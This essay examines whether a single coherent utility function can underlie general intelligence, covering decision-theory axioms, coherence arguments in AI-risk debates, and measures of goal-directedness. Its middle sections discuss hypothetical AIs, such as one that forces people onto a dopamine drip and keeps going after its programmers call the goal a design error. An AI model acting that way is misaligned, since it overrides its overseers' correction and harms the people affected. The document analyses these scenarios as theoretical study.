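# Can a coherent utility function drive complex, intelligent behaviour?

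## What does it mean to be driven by a coherent utility function?

A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. The idea belongs to decision theory, the study of how the beliefs and wants of an agent (a person, animal, firm or machine) affect its choices. In the standard version, expected utility theory, an agent works out the average utility of each action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and takes the action with the highest average. Economists use the theory to model shoppers and buyers of insurance, and some researchers who worry about advanced AI use it to predict what very capable machines would do.

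Some writers think an agent like that could not be intelligent in an open-ended way. They think a goal that ranks every outcome consistently and never changes is too simple, and that a mind needs several motives that partly conflict and shift over time. Others reply that a simple goal can require behaviour of any complexity. The disagreement is partly about terminology. The online essay *What are we assuming about utility functions?* begins by observing that people often argue "for" or "against" utility functions without explaining what they mean by one.

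### From preferences to numbers

Decision theorists usually start with preferences and then represent them with numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Any three numbers in the right order represent this ranking, such as 0, 1 and 2 or 0, 1 and 1,000 for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff. But these numbers don't show how much more the traveller likes one holiday than another, which matters when choosing between a guaranteed trip to Bangkok and a gamble on Cardiff that might end in Amsterdam.

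In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern derived the distances between utilities from preferences over lotteries. A lottery here is any set of outcomes with a probability attached to each, so moving house or taking a job counts as well as buying a ticket. They set four conditions on such preferences, now known as the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. A lifelong resident of Germany who simply has no view on Nebraska versus Wyoming breaks this axiom, since having no view differs from finding the two equally good.
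- Transitivity: an agent that likes apples at least as much as pears, and pears at least as much as quinces, likes apples at least as much as quinces.
- Continuity: if one outcome is worst, another best and a third in between, some gamble on the worst and the best is exactly as good as the one in between. People who cross a road to pick up a dropped ten-dollar note are accepting a minute chance of death for a small gain, so even death has its place on the scale.
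- Independence: mixing the same third prize, at the same probability, into two lotteries does not reverse the preference between them. A traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok also prefers "Cardiff on heads, Amsterdam on tails" to "Bangkok on heads, Amsterdam on tails".

Coherent preferences are preferences that satisfy all four. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the lotteries exactly as the agent does. In symbols, a lottery *L* that gives outcome *O*₁ with probability *p*₁, *O*₂ with probability *p*₂ and so on has expected utility

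EU(*L*) = *p*₁·*u*(*O*₁) + *p*₂·*u*(*O*₂) + …

and the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher EU.

The numbers come from the traveller's preferences between lotteries. Suppose the traveller is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. The traveller must now choose between two tickets. The first gives Cardiff or Amsterdam at even odds, and the second gives Bangkok with probability 0.6 and Amsterdam with probability 0.4. By independence, replacing Bangkok with that lottery makes the second ticket no better or worse. The second ticket is therefore equivalent to a 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise. The first ticket offers a 0.5 chance of Cardiff, so the traveller takes it.

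Setting *u*(Amsterdam) = 0, *u*(Bangkok) = 0.75 and *u*(Cardiff) = 1 gives the same two totals, 0.5 and 0.45. They match because the utility of Bangkok is the chance of Cardiff that the traveller would accept in exchange for it. The general proof repeats this step for every outcome between the worst and the best. The size of a utility matters as well as its rank. If the traveller had required a 0.9 chance of Cardiff to give up Bangkok, the second ticket would have had the higher total, 0.54 to 0.5.

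The utility function is unique except for its zero point and the size of its unit, which can be chosen freely, as with temperature. Utilities of 1 for Amsterdam, 4 for Bangkok and 5 for Cardiff describe the same traveller's preferences, and the tickets then score 3 and 2.8. So "twice as much utility" has no fixed meaning, and the theorem can't be used to compare one person's utilities with another's.

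The axioms do not restrict what an agent wants. A coherent agent can be selfish or altruistic, or can care only about holidays. It can also have many desires, even though its utility function assigns a single number to each outcome. A person who weighs pay against free time and friendship can have coherent preferences, as long as those trade-offs produce one consistent ranking. Conflicting motives make an agent incoherent only when it has no settled way of trading them off, or has several ways that contradict each other.

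Completeness is probably the axiom that fits real agents worst, and many philosophers deny that rationality requires it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey in requiring only that an agent could fill the gaps in its preferences without violating the other axioms. An agent with gaps generally has many utility functions that fit its preferences, one for each way of filling the gaps.

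Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem takes probabilities as given. A commenter on *What are we assuming about utility functions?* argues that it therefore cannot explain why expected-utility maximisers would arise in a world where agents are not given the odds, and that the explanation has to come from other theorems, which derive the agent's probabilities as well. Another commenter answers that a few well-understood coins are enough to infer an agent's probabilities. If you prefer A to B, and are indifferent between a 60 per cent chance of A (with B otherwise) and a bet that pays A if it rains and B if it does not, then you are treating rain as 60 per cent likely. The first commenter accepts this only for agents whose beliefs can be cleanly separated from their choices. The dispute matters more for explaining how coherent agents arise than for describing what they are, since on either account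 the agent multiplies probabilities by utilities, or at least behaves as though it did.

### A description or a working part?

The theorem implies that some function matches the agent's preferences, but not that the agent contains such a function the way a car contains an engine.

In her survey chapter *Decision Theory*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma separates "realist" readings of utility, on which it is a real psychological quantity such as strength of desire, from "constructivist" readings, on which it is a convenient way to represent preferences. Her example is a decision about whether to spend a year living on a boat. She assigns a utility of 200 to a year on a sound boat, 20 to a year with storm damage and 100 to a year at home, with even odds that the boat is seaworthy. Going has an expected utility of 110, so she should go. A realist would say the desires behind those numbers explain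 why she goes, while a constructivist would say she already prefers going and the numbers only represent that preference. Oddly, Thoma points out, the constructivist view makes "maximise your expected utility" empty advice, because people who satisfy the axioms already do so and people who break them have no utility function to maximise.

To be driven by a utility function, an agent needs the realist kind, which is a working part of how the agent chooses. For example, a navigation program estimates the travel time of every route and picks the fastest, so a programmer who changes how it ranks routes changes where the car goes. A commuter who takes the same roads out of habit may fit the same function perfectly, even though nothing in the commuter's head computes it.

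An observer can only partly tell the two apart from behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* says that the functions a theorem of this kind produces need not match the agent's actual beliefs and desires, and that another formula may fit the agent's psychology better. It adds that inference to the best explanation still seems to favour treating the functions as the agent's actual beliefs and desires. That inference seems reasonable for a person who deliberates, but much weaker for a system whose internal workings are unfamiliar.

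### States or histories?

The axioms also don't specify what counts as an outcome. It could be a state, meaning how the world is at one moment, or a history, meaning the whole sequence of states and actions. The AI researcher Richard Ngo analysed the difference in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019).

His main example is a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. If outcomes are states, and the traveller could have stayed put, this looks incoherent because the traveller has spent $150 to end up back at the start. If outcomes are histories, the same behaviour can be coherent, because the traveller may like round trips.

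On the state reading, Ngo defines the utility of a state as a fixed value for that state plus the expected value of the best course of action from there. Such an agent ignores the past, except as information about its current state and what will happen next. That rules out some ordinary aims. One of Ngo's examples is wanting to write a book that at least one person will read every year for a thousand years. The state of the world at any one moment cannot settle whether the writer succeeded, because records of earlier readers may have been lost or forged. Another is a musician who wants to play a great song from beginning to end, and who would not be content to play only the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest. People who care about keeping their word, and not just about the results of keeping it, plausibly have preferences over histories too.

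The history reading has the opposite problem of being too broad, because any behaviour maximises some utility function over histories, as the research group AI Impacts notes in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021). *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* avoids this by assigning value only to the final state.

Ngo notes that no theorem shows which reading is right. He has since added that he is no longer confident his two definitions are useful, though he stands by his overall argument. The distinction between caring about outcomes and caring about how they come about still holds, and a claim about "coherent agents" can be true for only one of these kinds of preference.

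### Coherent or fixed?

The four axioms apply to an agent's preferences at one time, so they do not restrict what it prefers later. Ngo observes that no coherence theorem requires an agent to keep the same utility function, and that people's utility functions might change through blackmail, brain damage or their own choice.

Ulysses is the classic example of someone whose preferences change over time. Before his ship reaches the sirens, he would most like to sail past them unbound and get home. Getting home tied to the mast, with some humiliation, is second best, and staying on the island for good is worst. He knows that once he hears the song he will want to stay, so he has himself tied up. His rankings before and during the song are each consistent, but they differ from each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes him as rational at the time of his first choice but, on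 one view, not rational over the whole voyage, because an unbound trip home would have been better by his original preferences.

Preferences can also be stable without being coherent. Someone might prefer apples to pears, pears to quinces, and quinces to apples all their life. A fruit-seller could exploit this incoherence by charging them for each swap until they had their original apple back.

An agent can change its plans a great deal without changing its utility function. A walker who packs an umbrella after hearing the forecast wants to stay dry, just as before, but has learned something about how to do it.

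The most demanding combination, strong coherence, means deciding, at least approximately, by maximising the expected value of one fixed utility function over states of the world. An agent can satisfy all four axioms at a given time and still be far from strongly coherent. So even a sound argument that no intelligent creature is strongly coherent may not rule out the weaker kinds of coherence.

### Reward, and what counts as intelligent

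Reward is a number that a learning system receives during training. Behaviour that leads to a high reward becomes more likely to recur. A utility function ranks outcomes by the agent's own preferences. A system trained on a reward may end up preferring something other than what was rewarded, or having no coherent preferences at all.

In this report, "complex, intelligent behaviour" means succeeding at many unfamiliar tasks, and finding another method when the usual one fails. A musical clock doesn't qualify, however intricate its hourly routine, because it repeats that routine whatever its circumstances. Great skill at a single task doesn't qualify either. An agent need not be conscious or resemble a human, so an octopus or a computer program could qualify.

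## Why think that one consistent goal is too simple for intelligence?

The sceptics are mostly answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects any sufficiently advanced AI to behave as if it had a consistent utility function. In outline, he argues that incoherent decisions are foolish and a general intelligence should not behave foolishly, so its decisions must be coherent, which amounts to having a utility function. Having circular preferences, like the fruit-seller's customer, or allocating resources inconsistently would be foolish in this sense.

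The pseudonymous forum writer chaosmage (2017), in *Could utility functions be for narrow AI only*, agrees that incoherence is foolish and that coherence amounts to a utility function, but doubts that a general intelligence has to avoid foolishness. Chaosmage thinks utility functions suit narrow AI, meaning software for one kind of task, such as winning a game or sharing out scarce computing time. Researchers may have carried the idea over to general AI because the two sound alike.

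### The uses of foolishness

Humans are the most intelligent organisms, yet chaosmage thinks they have no utility function and decide very incoherently. Simpler creatures look more coherent. Apes have far fewer behaviours than people and switch between them fairly predictably. Anyone who knows a particular cat can roughly predict its day. Earthworms follow nutrients and occasionally mate, and chaosmage thinks a complete computer model of the bacterium *E. coli* would give us its exact utility function. If coherence falls as intelligence rises, it seems odd to expect a general intelligence to be perfectly coherent.

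This comparison equates predictability with coherence. Oscar Cunningham, a commenter on the post, offers the *Sphex* wasp as a counterexample. The wasp leaves a paralysed insect outside its nest while it goes in to inspect. If an experimenter moves the insect a few inches, the wasp drags it back and inspects the nest again, by some accounts endlessly. The wasp is very predictable, but it is following a fixed routine, not weighing outcomes. Simple organisms also have fewer options, and another commenter suggests that people with only a cat's options would look like equally simple maximisers. So the comparison mostly shows that intelligent creatures are harder to predict, which you would expect whether or not they had utility functions.

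Chaosmage's more interesting argument is that people devote their lives to projects that nearly always fail but very occasionally benefit everyone. Before Einstein transformed physics, he was not obviously saner than contemporaries who gave their careers to phrenology. Many people paddled canoes over the horizon, and most of them died, before every little island in the Pacific was settled. An agent that took only sensible steps towards one goal might never have set out.

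But here the species benefits while the individual bears the harm. That is a reason to want people to care about different things, and each person's preferences could still be perfectly coherent. A canoeist who would rather see what lies beyond the horizon than live a long life is taking a good gamble by their own standards. As Cunningham points out, a coherent agent would also try long shots when the expected gain justified them.

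Chaosmage also thinks that utility functions would isolate agents from each other. Two agents with the same function are arguably two copies of one agent, and two with different functions are irrelevant to each other at best and enemies at worst. Yet people think better in groups. Ten people talking for an hour often find a solution that one person would miss in ten hours.

Agents with consistent goals seem able to benefit from dealing with each other, whether their goals are the same or different. Two doctors who want exactly the same thing for a patient can still know different things, so it helps them to talk. Agents that want different things can trade if each prefers the outcome with the trade to the outcome without it. Only agents with directly opposed goals have nothing to offer each other.

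### One goal or many?

The post's main objection is that an AI with one unchanging utility function has one unchanging goal, and chaosmage can't think of any intelligent creature like that. In chaosmage's opinion, the humans who come closest are the least intelligent.

A single function can hold several desires, though. Cunningham imagines a shopper who may take any ten fruits from a market and whose utility is

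*u* = √(number of apples) + √(number of oranges)

Ten apples give a utility of about 3.16, and nine apples with one orange give 4. Five of each give about 4.47, the highest possible for ten pieces of fruit. The shopper behaves like someone with two competing wants because each extra apple adds less utility than the one before. The same method can combine any number of wants, but it doesn't allow the trade-off between them to drift for no reason. Chaosmage would have to show that such drift is useful.

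The economist Amartya Sen made a version of this argument much earlier. "Rational Fools" (1977) objects that economists use one preference ordering to represent a person's interests, their welfare, their idea of what they ought to do and their actual choices. In the passage reproduced in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), Sen allows that such a person may be "rational" in the limited sense of choosing consistently, but says that anyone with no use for the distinctions between these concepts must be "a bit of a fool". Someone who keeps a promise against their own interest may well have a consistent ranking with promise-keeping at the top, but to arrive at it they had to distinguish what would benefit them from what they owed. Sen's objection is therefore mainly that a single ranking leaves out most of the thinking behind it, rather than that no such ranking can exist.

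In a reply to another commenter, Cunningham says that chaosmage's post raises the harder question of which von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms it would help an agent to break. One commenter suggests an agent that cares about one thing absolutely and uses a second only to break ties. An example would be a rescue service that always picks the plan with the most expected survivors and considers cost only when two plans tie. It breaks the continuity axiom, because it would pay any price to avoid the tiniest extra risk to one life, and no ordinary utility function represents its preferences. This may be a reasonable way to run a rescue service, but the example doesn't help the sceptics much, because the service is at least as rigid as any utility maximiser.

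The post ends with the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Chaosmage does not deny that someone could build one, or that it might be unstoppable, but classes it as narrow AI because it would lack whatever we look for in general intelligence. Perhaps what it lacks has to do with play, which seems to go with intelligence in animals and looks incoherent. The disagreement here is partly about the word "intelligent", since most people would apply it to a machine that could outwit all of humanity, however dull its goal.

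### Flexible minds and fixed rules

An earlier argument, also from online forums, is that a programmer could hardly expect a precise rule defining utility to control an intelligent agent. On this view, such an agent has fluid concepts, draws analogies nobody planned, and can question why it is doing what it is doing. It could therefore question the rule too, and reinterpret it.

The usual answer is that stepping back means checking a nearby goal against a more distant one. A student who drops a course because it won't help them become a nurse has revised one goal to serve another. There must eventually be a highest goal, and no further goal could give the agent a reason to revise it. People who press the flexibility argument think this gets the order wrong for humans, who often make up their highest goals last. The student knows exactly what passing Thursday's exam involves, but their idea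 of "a good life" is vague and changes whenever they think about it.

That seems to me a fair description of many people, but it is weak evidence about every possible mind. Humans are also made of biological tissue, and few people conclude that intelligence requires it. And a flexible whole doesn't need flexible parts. Water flows, although a water molecule is not a liquid, and a chess program can invent a manoeuvre its programmers never imagined without any change to the rules of chess.

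### Loosemore's two designs

In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Richard Loosemore (2014) turned the complaint about rigid rules into an argument about how engineers build minds. He criticised a set of predictions about AI disasters. In the one that gives the paper its title, programmers tell a very powerful AI to maximise human happiness, and it forces everyone onto a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure. Loosemore thinks these predictions assume a particular design, which he calls Canonical Logical AI.

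An AI of this kind stores its knowledge as statements made of symbols that each stand for an identifiable thing in the world. It attaches a degree of truth to each statement and derives new ones by logical rules. A separate component holds its goals, breaks them into subgoals and gives every state of the world a number. The AI acts to maximise the expected value of that number. This design is close to strong coherence, with the utility function as a working part.

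His alternative is Swarm Relaxation Intelligence, a system of many small elements, most of which mean nothing on their own. Each element keeps adjusting to fit the others under a large number of weak constraints, which the system can violate when enough other constraints pull the opposite way. Goals work the same way as thoughts, so no single statement of a goal can control the whole system.

Loosemore took the idea of weak constraints from McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton's *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986). McClelland describes sitting at a keyboard and reaching for a small knob on the desk, with a coffee mug in the way. As his arm extended, his hand turned just in time to miss the mug, and he gripped the knob with his hand upside down. The positions of the knob, mug and keyboard and the joints of his arm together determined the movement, without a plan that he was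 aware of. Similarly, people can identify three smudged letters, each unreadable alone, because only one combination makes a word. McClelland and colleagues add that a machine working through constraints one at a time slows down with each new constraint, whereas people often get faster when constraints are added.

Loosemore then compares how many examples of each kind of intelligence existed in 2014. He counts no logical AIs with human-level general ability and about seven billion swarm relaxation intelligences, namely people. But people are all one species, which makes them closer to one example than to seven billion, and they count only if his theory of the brain is right. Nobody had built a general AI of the swarm type either, as he acknowledged in a longer version of the paper.

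AI has since moved somewhat in his direction. The most capable systems are neural networks, which store their knowledge in billions of numerical connections rather than in a list of logical statements. But engineers train those networks by adjusting the connections to improve a numerical score, so their success doesn't show that intelligence is incompatible with a single objective.

A system that balances many weak constraints can also be maximising a utility function. Suppose each constraint has a weight, and the system looks for the plan with the highest total weight of satisfied constraints. Pleasure has a weight of 10, and forty other considerations, such as consent, exercise and friendship, have a weight of 1 each. The dopamine drip satisfies only the pleasure constraint and scores 10. An ordinary life with half the pleasure and thirty of the other considerations scores 5 + 30 = 35.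 The system would therefore reject the drip, as Loosemore says it would. But if it always used those weights, and averaged the scores over possible outcomes, it would be maximising a utility function. His design avoids this only if the weights change with context in ways that no single ranking captures.

Slime Mold Time Mold's *The Mind in the Wheel* (2025) contrasts reward maximisers, which it calls always unstable, with control systems such as thermostats and cruise control, which engineers can make very stable. An AI whose only goal is to keep the number of packages being sent at zero can stop working once the number gets there. But "the closer to zero, the better" is also a utility function, so the difference is between goals an agent can finish and goals it can't. Even an agent with a finishable goal might keep working to make sure the number stays at zero.

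### Would a logical AI fall apart?

Loosemore thinks the logical design is unstable as well as unproven. The dopamine story works only if the AI obeys what he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility, which means that once it has reached a conclusion, it cannot consider that its own reasoning may have gone wrong. Yet any highly intelligent AI would know that its reasoning is fallible, because its abstract symbols have blurred meanings, its probabilities contain errors, and it has to cut searches short for lack of time. When the programmers tell the AI that the drip plan is plainly the result of a design error, it carries on as if it were infallible, despite knowing that it is not.

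Loosemore expects an AI in this position to notice the contradiction and redesign itself as a swarm relaxation system. In the longer version, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he adds that the AI would probably never get that far. An AI that ignored overwhelming evidence about the drip would have ignored evidence throughout its "childhood", and could hardly have become superintelligent. He also notes that real developers put sanity checks into their systems. As developers add more checks, the checks do more of the work, until they do all of it in a swarm relaxation system.

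The main reply is that Loosemore has confused beliefs with goals. A commenter on *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* agrees that the doctrine is crazy but denies that Yudkowsky holds it. The AI in the story listens to the protests, updates its beliefs and understands that its programmers regard the goal as a mistake. It carries on because they programmed it to make humans happy, not to do what its programmers wanted. Another commenter suggests "goal infallibility" as a better name, because the AI can doubt any of its beliefs about the world but has no standard by which its goal could be wrong.

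A commenter on *The genie knows but doesn't care* gives a simpler example. A program calculates a tennis ball's path so that a racket can hit the ball, but one wrong instruction makes the racket always dodge it. The calculation is correct, and a better one would only help the racket dodge. Similarly, evolution favoured sex because it leads to children, but learning this does not make people give up contraception.

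Loosemore answers that he coined the doctrine as shorthand for exactly this behaviour, in which an AI sticks to the literal wording of a goal despite all the evidence about what the goal was for. He agrees that some planning mechanisms would produce it. But he thinks they would make an AI behave foolishly all the time, so it would never learn enough to outsmart anyone.

The reply seems right about the contradiction. An AI that misjudges the strength of a bridge fails by its own standards, so it has a reason to improve. It has no such reason if it correctly works out how to put everyone on a drip, because that is a failure only by our standards. Nothing need have gone wrong while it was developing, since learning about bridges, people and drips would have served its goal.

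Loosemore's engineering point is harder to dismiss. The reply assumes that nothing the AI learns affects its goal, but his defenders say that nobody has a reason to build a general AI that way and that doing so would take extra work. If an AI learns what "happiness" means in the same way as it learns everything else, its goal may keep changing as it learns. Loosemore's point is about which designs people will build, so a logical argument can't settle it. *Bounded Alignment* (2025) similarly describes a general AI whose behaviour emerges from its surroundings and its many internal states, but it concludes that such agents will inevitably be capable of dangerous behaviour, whereas Loosemore expected them to be safe.

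### Four claims that are easy to confuse

These arguments support different conclusions, and evidence against one conclusion can leave the others standing.

The impossibility claim is that no coherent utility function can produce complex, intelligent behaviour. Chaosmage comes close to this claim in proposing that no single, unchanging utility function can describe general intelligence, and the flexibility argument suggests something similar. The impossibility claim is the easiest of the four to refute, because one counterexample is enough. A proof that some coherent agent would behave intelligently would refute it, even if nobody could ever build the agent.

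The insufficiency claim is that a coherent utility function contributes little to intelligence, which comes mostly from other parts of the agent. In McClelland's knob example, wanting the knob was simple, and the skill lay in getting a hand to it. Sen's complaint about the single ranking is another version of this claim. A brilliant machine with a fixed goal would not refute it, since the machine's brilliance might come entirely from its planning and knowledge. Better evidence against the claim would be a general-purpose learner that acquired a wide range of skills because it pursued one well-chosen goal, and failed to acquire them without that goal.

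The boundedness claim is that several partly conflicting motives work better than one consistent goal for agents with limited knowledge, memory and computing time. This is the most charitable reading of chaosmage's remarks about play and fool's errands: an agent that can't calculate which long shots are worth taking may do better if it enjoys trying things. An ideal agent with unlimited computing power is not a counterexample, because the claim doesn't cover it. A fair test would give the same resources to agents with one goal and agents with several, and compare how they do in many different environments. If the single-goal agents did as well, that would be evidence against the claim.

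Finally, the formation claim is that evolution and machine learning do not produce strongly coherent agents, and that the agents they do produce do not become strongly coherent later. Chaosmage's comparison of species and Loosemore's seven billion people support this claim much better than they support impossibility, because they are evidence about which minds have arisen, not which could exist. The formation claim would lose support if AI systems grew steadily more coherent as they became more capable, or if agents with conflicting motives tended to remove the conflicts. Grace (2021) argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that there is pressure in that direction. Loosemore predicts instead that even a rigidly logical AI would choose to loosen its own goals.

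## Does consistency by itself limit what an agent can do?

A few lines of argument refute the claim that no coherent utility function can produce complex, intelligent behaviour. The argument uses the idea of a policy, a complete rule for what an agent does in each situation it may meet.

Every policy π maximises expected utility under some utility function. One such function assigns 1 to every history in which the agent does what π prescribes at every step, and 0 to every other history. An agent that follows π is certain to produce a history worth 1, however the world responds, so its expected utility is 1. No policy can do better, because no history is worth more than 1.

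If π uses coin tosses, a function that gives every history the same utility makes π optimal, because every policy is then equally good. If π doesn't use coin tosses, the 1-or-0 function makes it the only optimal policy, apart from policies that differ from it only in situations that never come up.

It matters that a single departure from π loses all the utility, because a function that gave one point per correct step could score a departure higher than obedience. Suppose π told a robot to walk off a cliff at the third of a hundred steps. Under that function, the robot would get 3 points if it obeyed and 99 if it skipped only that step.

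*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research plan for training AI systems on people's feedback, uses the same construction more hopefully, to argue that a reward can make acceptable behaviour optimal if such behaviour is possible at all. The agent receives this reward only while its history is acceptable. In practice, a learning system may be unable to represent this reward or to learn it from a reasonable amount of data.

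### The twitching creature

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used the result above to dispute a conclusion people often draw from Yudkowsky's argument, that an advanced AI will pursue some goal relentlessly and gather resources along the way. In Grace's retelling, a creature that just twitches on the ground, pursuing no goal and gathering no resources, also maximises a utility function, one that gives 1 to whichever twitch it in fact makes after each exact history of the world. An agent that always takes the option labelled "A" is equally coherent.

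Shah thinks people may well build goal-directed AI anyway, but for reasons to do with people and engineering. Grace replies that creatures whose actual preferences conflict still face pressure towards coherence, whatever their behaviour looks like from outside.

The construction works as well for Marie Curie as for the twitching creature. Whatever policy she followed, some utility function over histories makes it optimal, so the impossibility claim is false if outcomes are histories. But this function only restates her policy by assigning a 1 to what the policy prescribes, so nobody could use it to build a second Curie without already knowing everything she would do. Chaosmage's worry about single, unchanging goals was presumably not about functions like that.

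The axioms still rule out some preferences over histories. Someone who prefers history A to B, B to C, and C to A violates transitivity, whatever the histories contain. But an observer can't establish a violation from behaviour alone, because a person who gives circular answers on a questionnaire may simply want to give those answers.

### Three rooms and a battery

Coherence starts to restrict behaviour once we say what the agent cares about. For example, a robot might start in room A of a flat with three rooms, A, B and C, and a door between each pair. It has 10 units of charge and three turns. On each turn it can stay put without using any charge or use 1 unit to move to another room. If it goes from A to B to C and back to A, it finishes with 7 units.

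Suppose its utility depends only on the final room and the final charge, and that in any given room it prefers more charge. Then circling can't be optimal. By staying put, the robot would have finished in A with 10 units, and

*u*(A, 10) > *u*(A, 7)

whatever else the function says about the rooms.

Moving to B and stopping there can be optimal. If the robot values being in B as much as 5 units of charge, it scores 9 + 5 = 14 there, against 10 for staying in A. Reaching B by way of C can't be optimal, because the robot arrives with 8 units instead of 9. In general, a plan is optimal for some function of this kind exactly when no other plan reaches the same room with more charge. In that case, a large enough bonus for that room makes the plan optimal, so coherence here rules out wasting charge but doesn't determine which room the robot goes to.

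This result needs both assumptions. A robot that prefers an empty battery has a reason to circle. So does a robot whose utility depends on its history, if it values a full lap as much as 4 units of charge, because circling then scores 7 + 4 = 11 and staying put scores 10. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms don't imply either assumption, so both have to come from knowledge of the robot, for example that its makers trained it to save power.

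### Never the same room twice

Outside toy examples, it is hard to prove even that an agent is wasting resources. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, Ngo points out that an agent never returns to exactly the state it left. The traveller who returns to San Francisco is slightly older and remembers the trip. The robot returns to room A with its wheels more worn and one more lap in its log. If the log counts as part of the state, a utility function over final states can reward laps, which makes circling coherent again.

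Ngo also notes that the axioms concern hypothetical choices, while an observer sees real choices made one after another. Someone who has just won $1 million will probably value the next cash prize less, so they can choose differently before and after the win without being inconsistent.

In everyday life we ignore small differences between states. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, Ngo would take that as evidence of incoherence, although strictly speaking the second offer leads to a new state, in which the person has an ice cream and remembers refusing one. But no axiom prevents an agent from caring enormously about a small difference, such as a change in the pattern of static on a television. Some small differences should matter. For example, a robot that returns to room A may have used its 3 units well if it now knows where the charger is.

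Ngo concludes that coherence restricts behaviour only if we sort outcomes by the features humans find important, and that the usual theorems then don't apply. He would stop using formal coherence to predict real behaviour and talk instead about goal-directedness, which is admittedly a matter of judgement.

That may give up too much, because we can test a guess about which features matter to an agent. If we suspect that the robot likes laps, we could lock one of its usual doors and open a new one beside it. A robot that wants laps should use the new door, while one with a fixed steering routine will keep bumping into the old one.

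### Which description is shorter?

In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but thinks it misses a connection between coherence and goals. Every object maximises some utility function, but modelling it that way is only sometimes useful. A creature that only twitches can be modelled by a very short program that prints "twitch" over and over. Modelling it as a maximiser takes a utility function for twitching plus a planner, a procedure that searches for the actions with the highest expected utility. The planner makes the model longer without adding any new predictions.

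By contrast, a list of a strong chess program's replies to every possible position would be absurdly long. We can predict much of its play from the rules of chess, the goal of winning and a good planner, which together take only a few pages to describe.

A description that uses the utility function in the proof is always longer than the policy alone, because the function contains a copy of the policy and the description also needs a planner.

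*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) gives a way to calculate whether a system is better described as a "device" or as an "agent". A device description states how the system's outputs depend on its inputs, while an agent description states what the system optimises. Newton's laws describe a falling stone better than a desire to reach the ground, which doesn't explain the stone's curved path. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it's cold, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the temperature near the setting". The part of the Go program AlphaGo that picks moves without searching ahead is purely reactive, but "it wants to win" is a far simpler description than its enormous list of numerical weights.

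Their method starts with even odds between agent and device. In one version, each description gets a weight of 2^(−*length in bits*), so a description that is ten bits shorter starts out 1,024 times heavier. The observer multiplies each weight by the probability that the description gave to the behaviour actually observed, then adds up the results for all agent descriptions and all device descriptions:

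P(agent | behaviour) = agent total ÷ (agent total + device total)

Orseau and colleagues tried a simpler version on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. In the agent descriptions, the triangle headed for one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. In the device descriptions, it reacted to the square in front of it and its own last move, which allows about 10¹⁴ different rules. An agent description fitted some paths better, and a device description fitted others better. The triangle could switch to a different balloon and still count as an agent, provided it switched rarely. So it can be useful to describe a system by its goals even when those goals change and the system therefore isn't strongly coherent.

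The method has a weakness, because a device description can be any program, including one that runs a planner on a goal. If running time isn't penalized, redescribing an agent as a device adds at most a fixed length, that of a program that interprets agent descriptions. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalizing running time too. But the time spent planning isn't counted for agent descriptions, so almost everything might then look like an agent, and they propose a heavier penalty on complicated goals to compensate. Whether something counts as an agent depends partly on these choices, and they call their definition of agency relative.

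### Scoring a mouse

Another measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), quantifies how well a goal predicts behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a mouse that starts in the middle of a grid. Cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The suspected utility function gives +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The calculation has four steps.

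1. For every level of success a cheese-seeking mouse could have, take the most random behaviour that achieves it. This assumes nothing about the mouse beyond its goal and its competence. Each such model mouse moves towards the cheese with probability e^β ÷ (e^β + e^(−β)), where β measures how reliably it pursues the goal. At β = 0 it moves at random.
2. Choose the β that best predicts the real mouse. Here β = ln 2, or about 0.69, which gives a probability of 2 ÷ 2.5 = 0.8.
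3. Average the natural logarithm of the probability that this model gave to each actual move: 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50.
4. Subtract the score for predicting by coin toss, which is ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69. The result is −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, and shouldn't, since the unit of utility is arbitrary. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that putting a minus sign on this mouse's score would distinguish the two cases.

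Good predictions allow a shorter record. Writing down 1,000 left-or-right moves takes 1,000 bits if you can't predict them at all. If you know where the cheese was each time and that the mouse goes for it 80 per cent of the time, about 722 bits are enough. Describing the mouse as a cheese-seeker therefore saves space overall if the description takes fewer than 278 bits.

MEG would be useless if the goal could refer to the mouse's own moves, because the function in the proof would then give every policy without coin tosses the top score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goals that concern other things, such as where the mouse ends up. They mention penalising complicated utility functions as an alternative. For the same reason, they think we would learn little from measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces.

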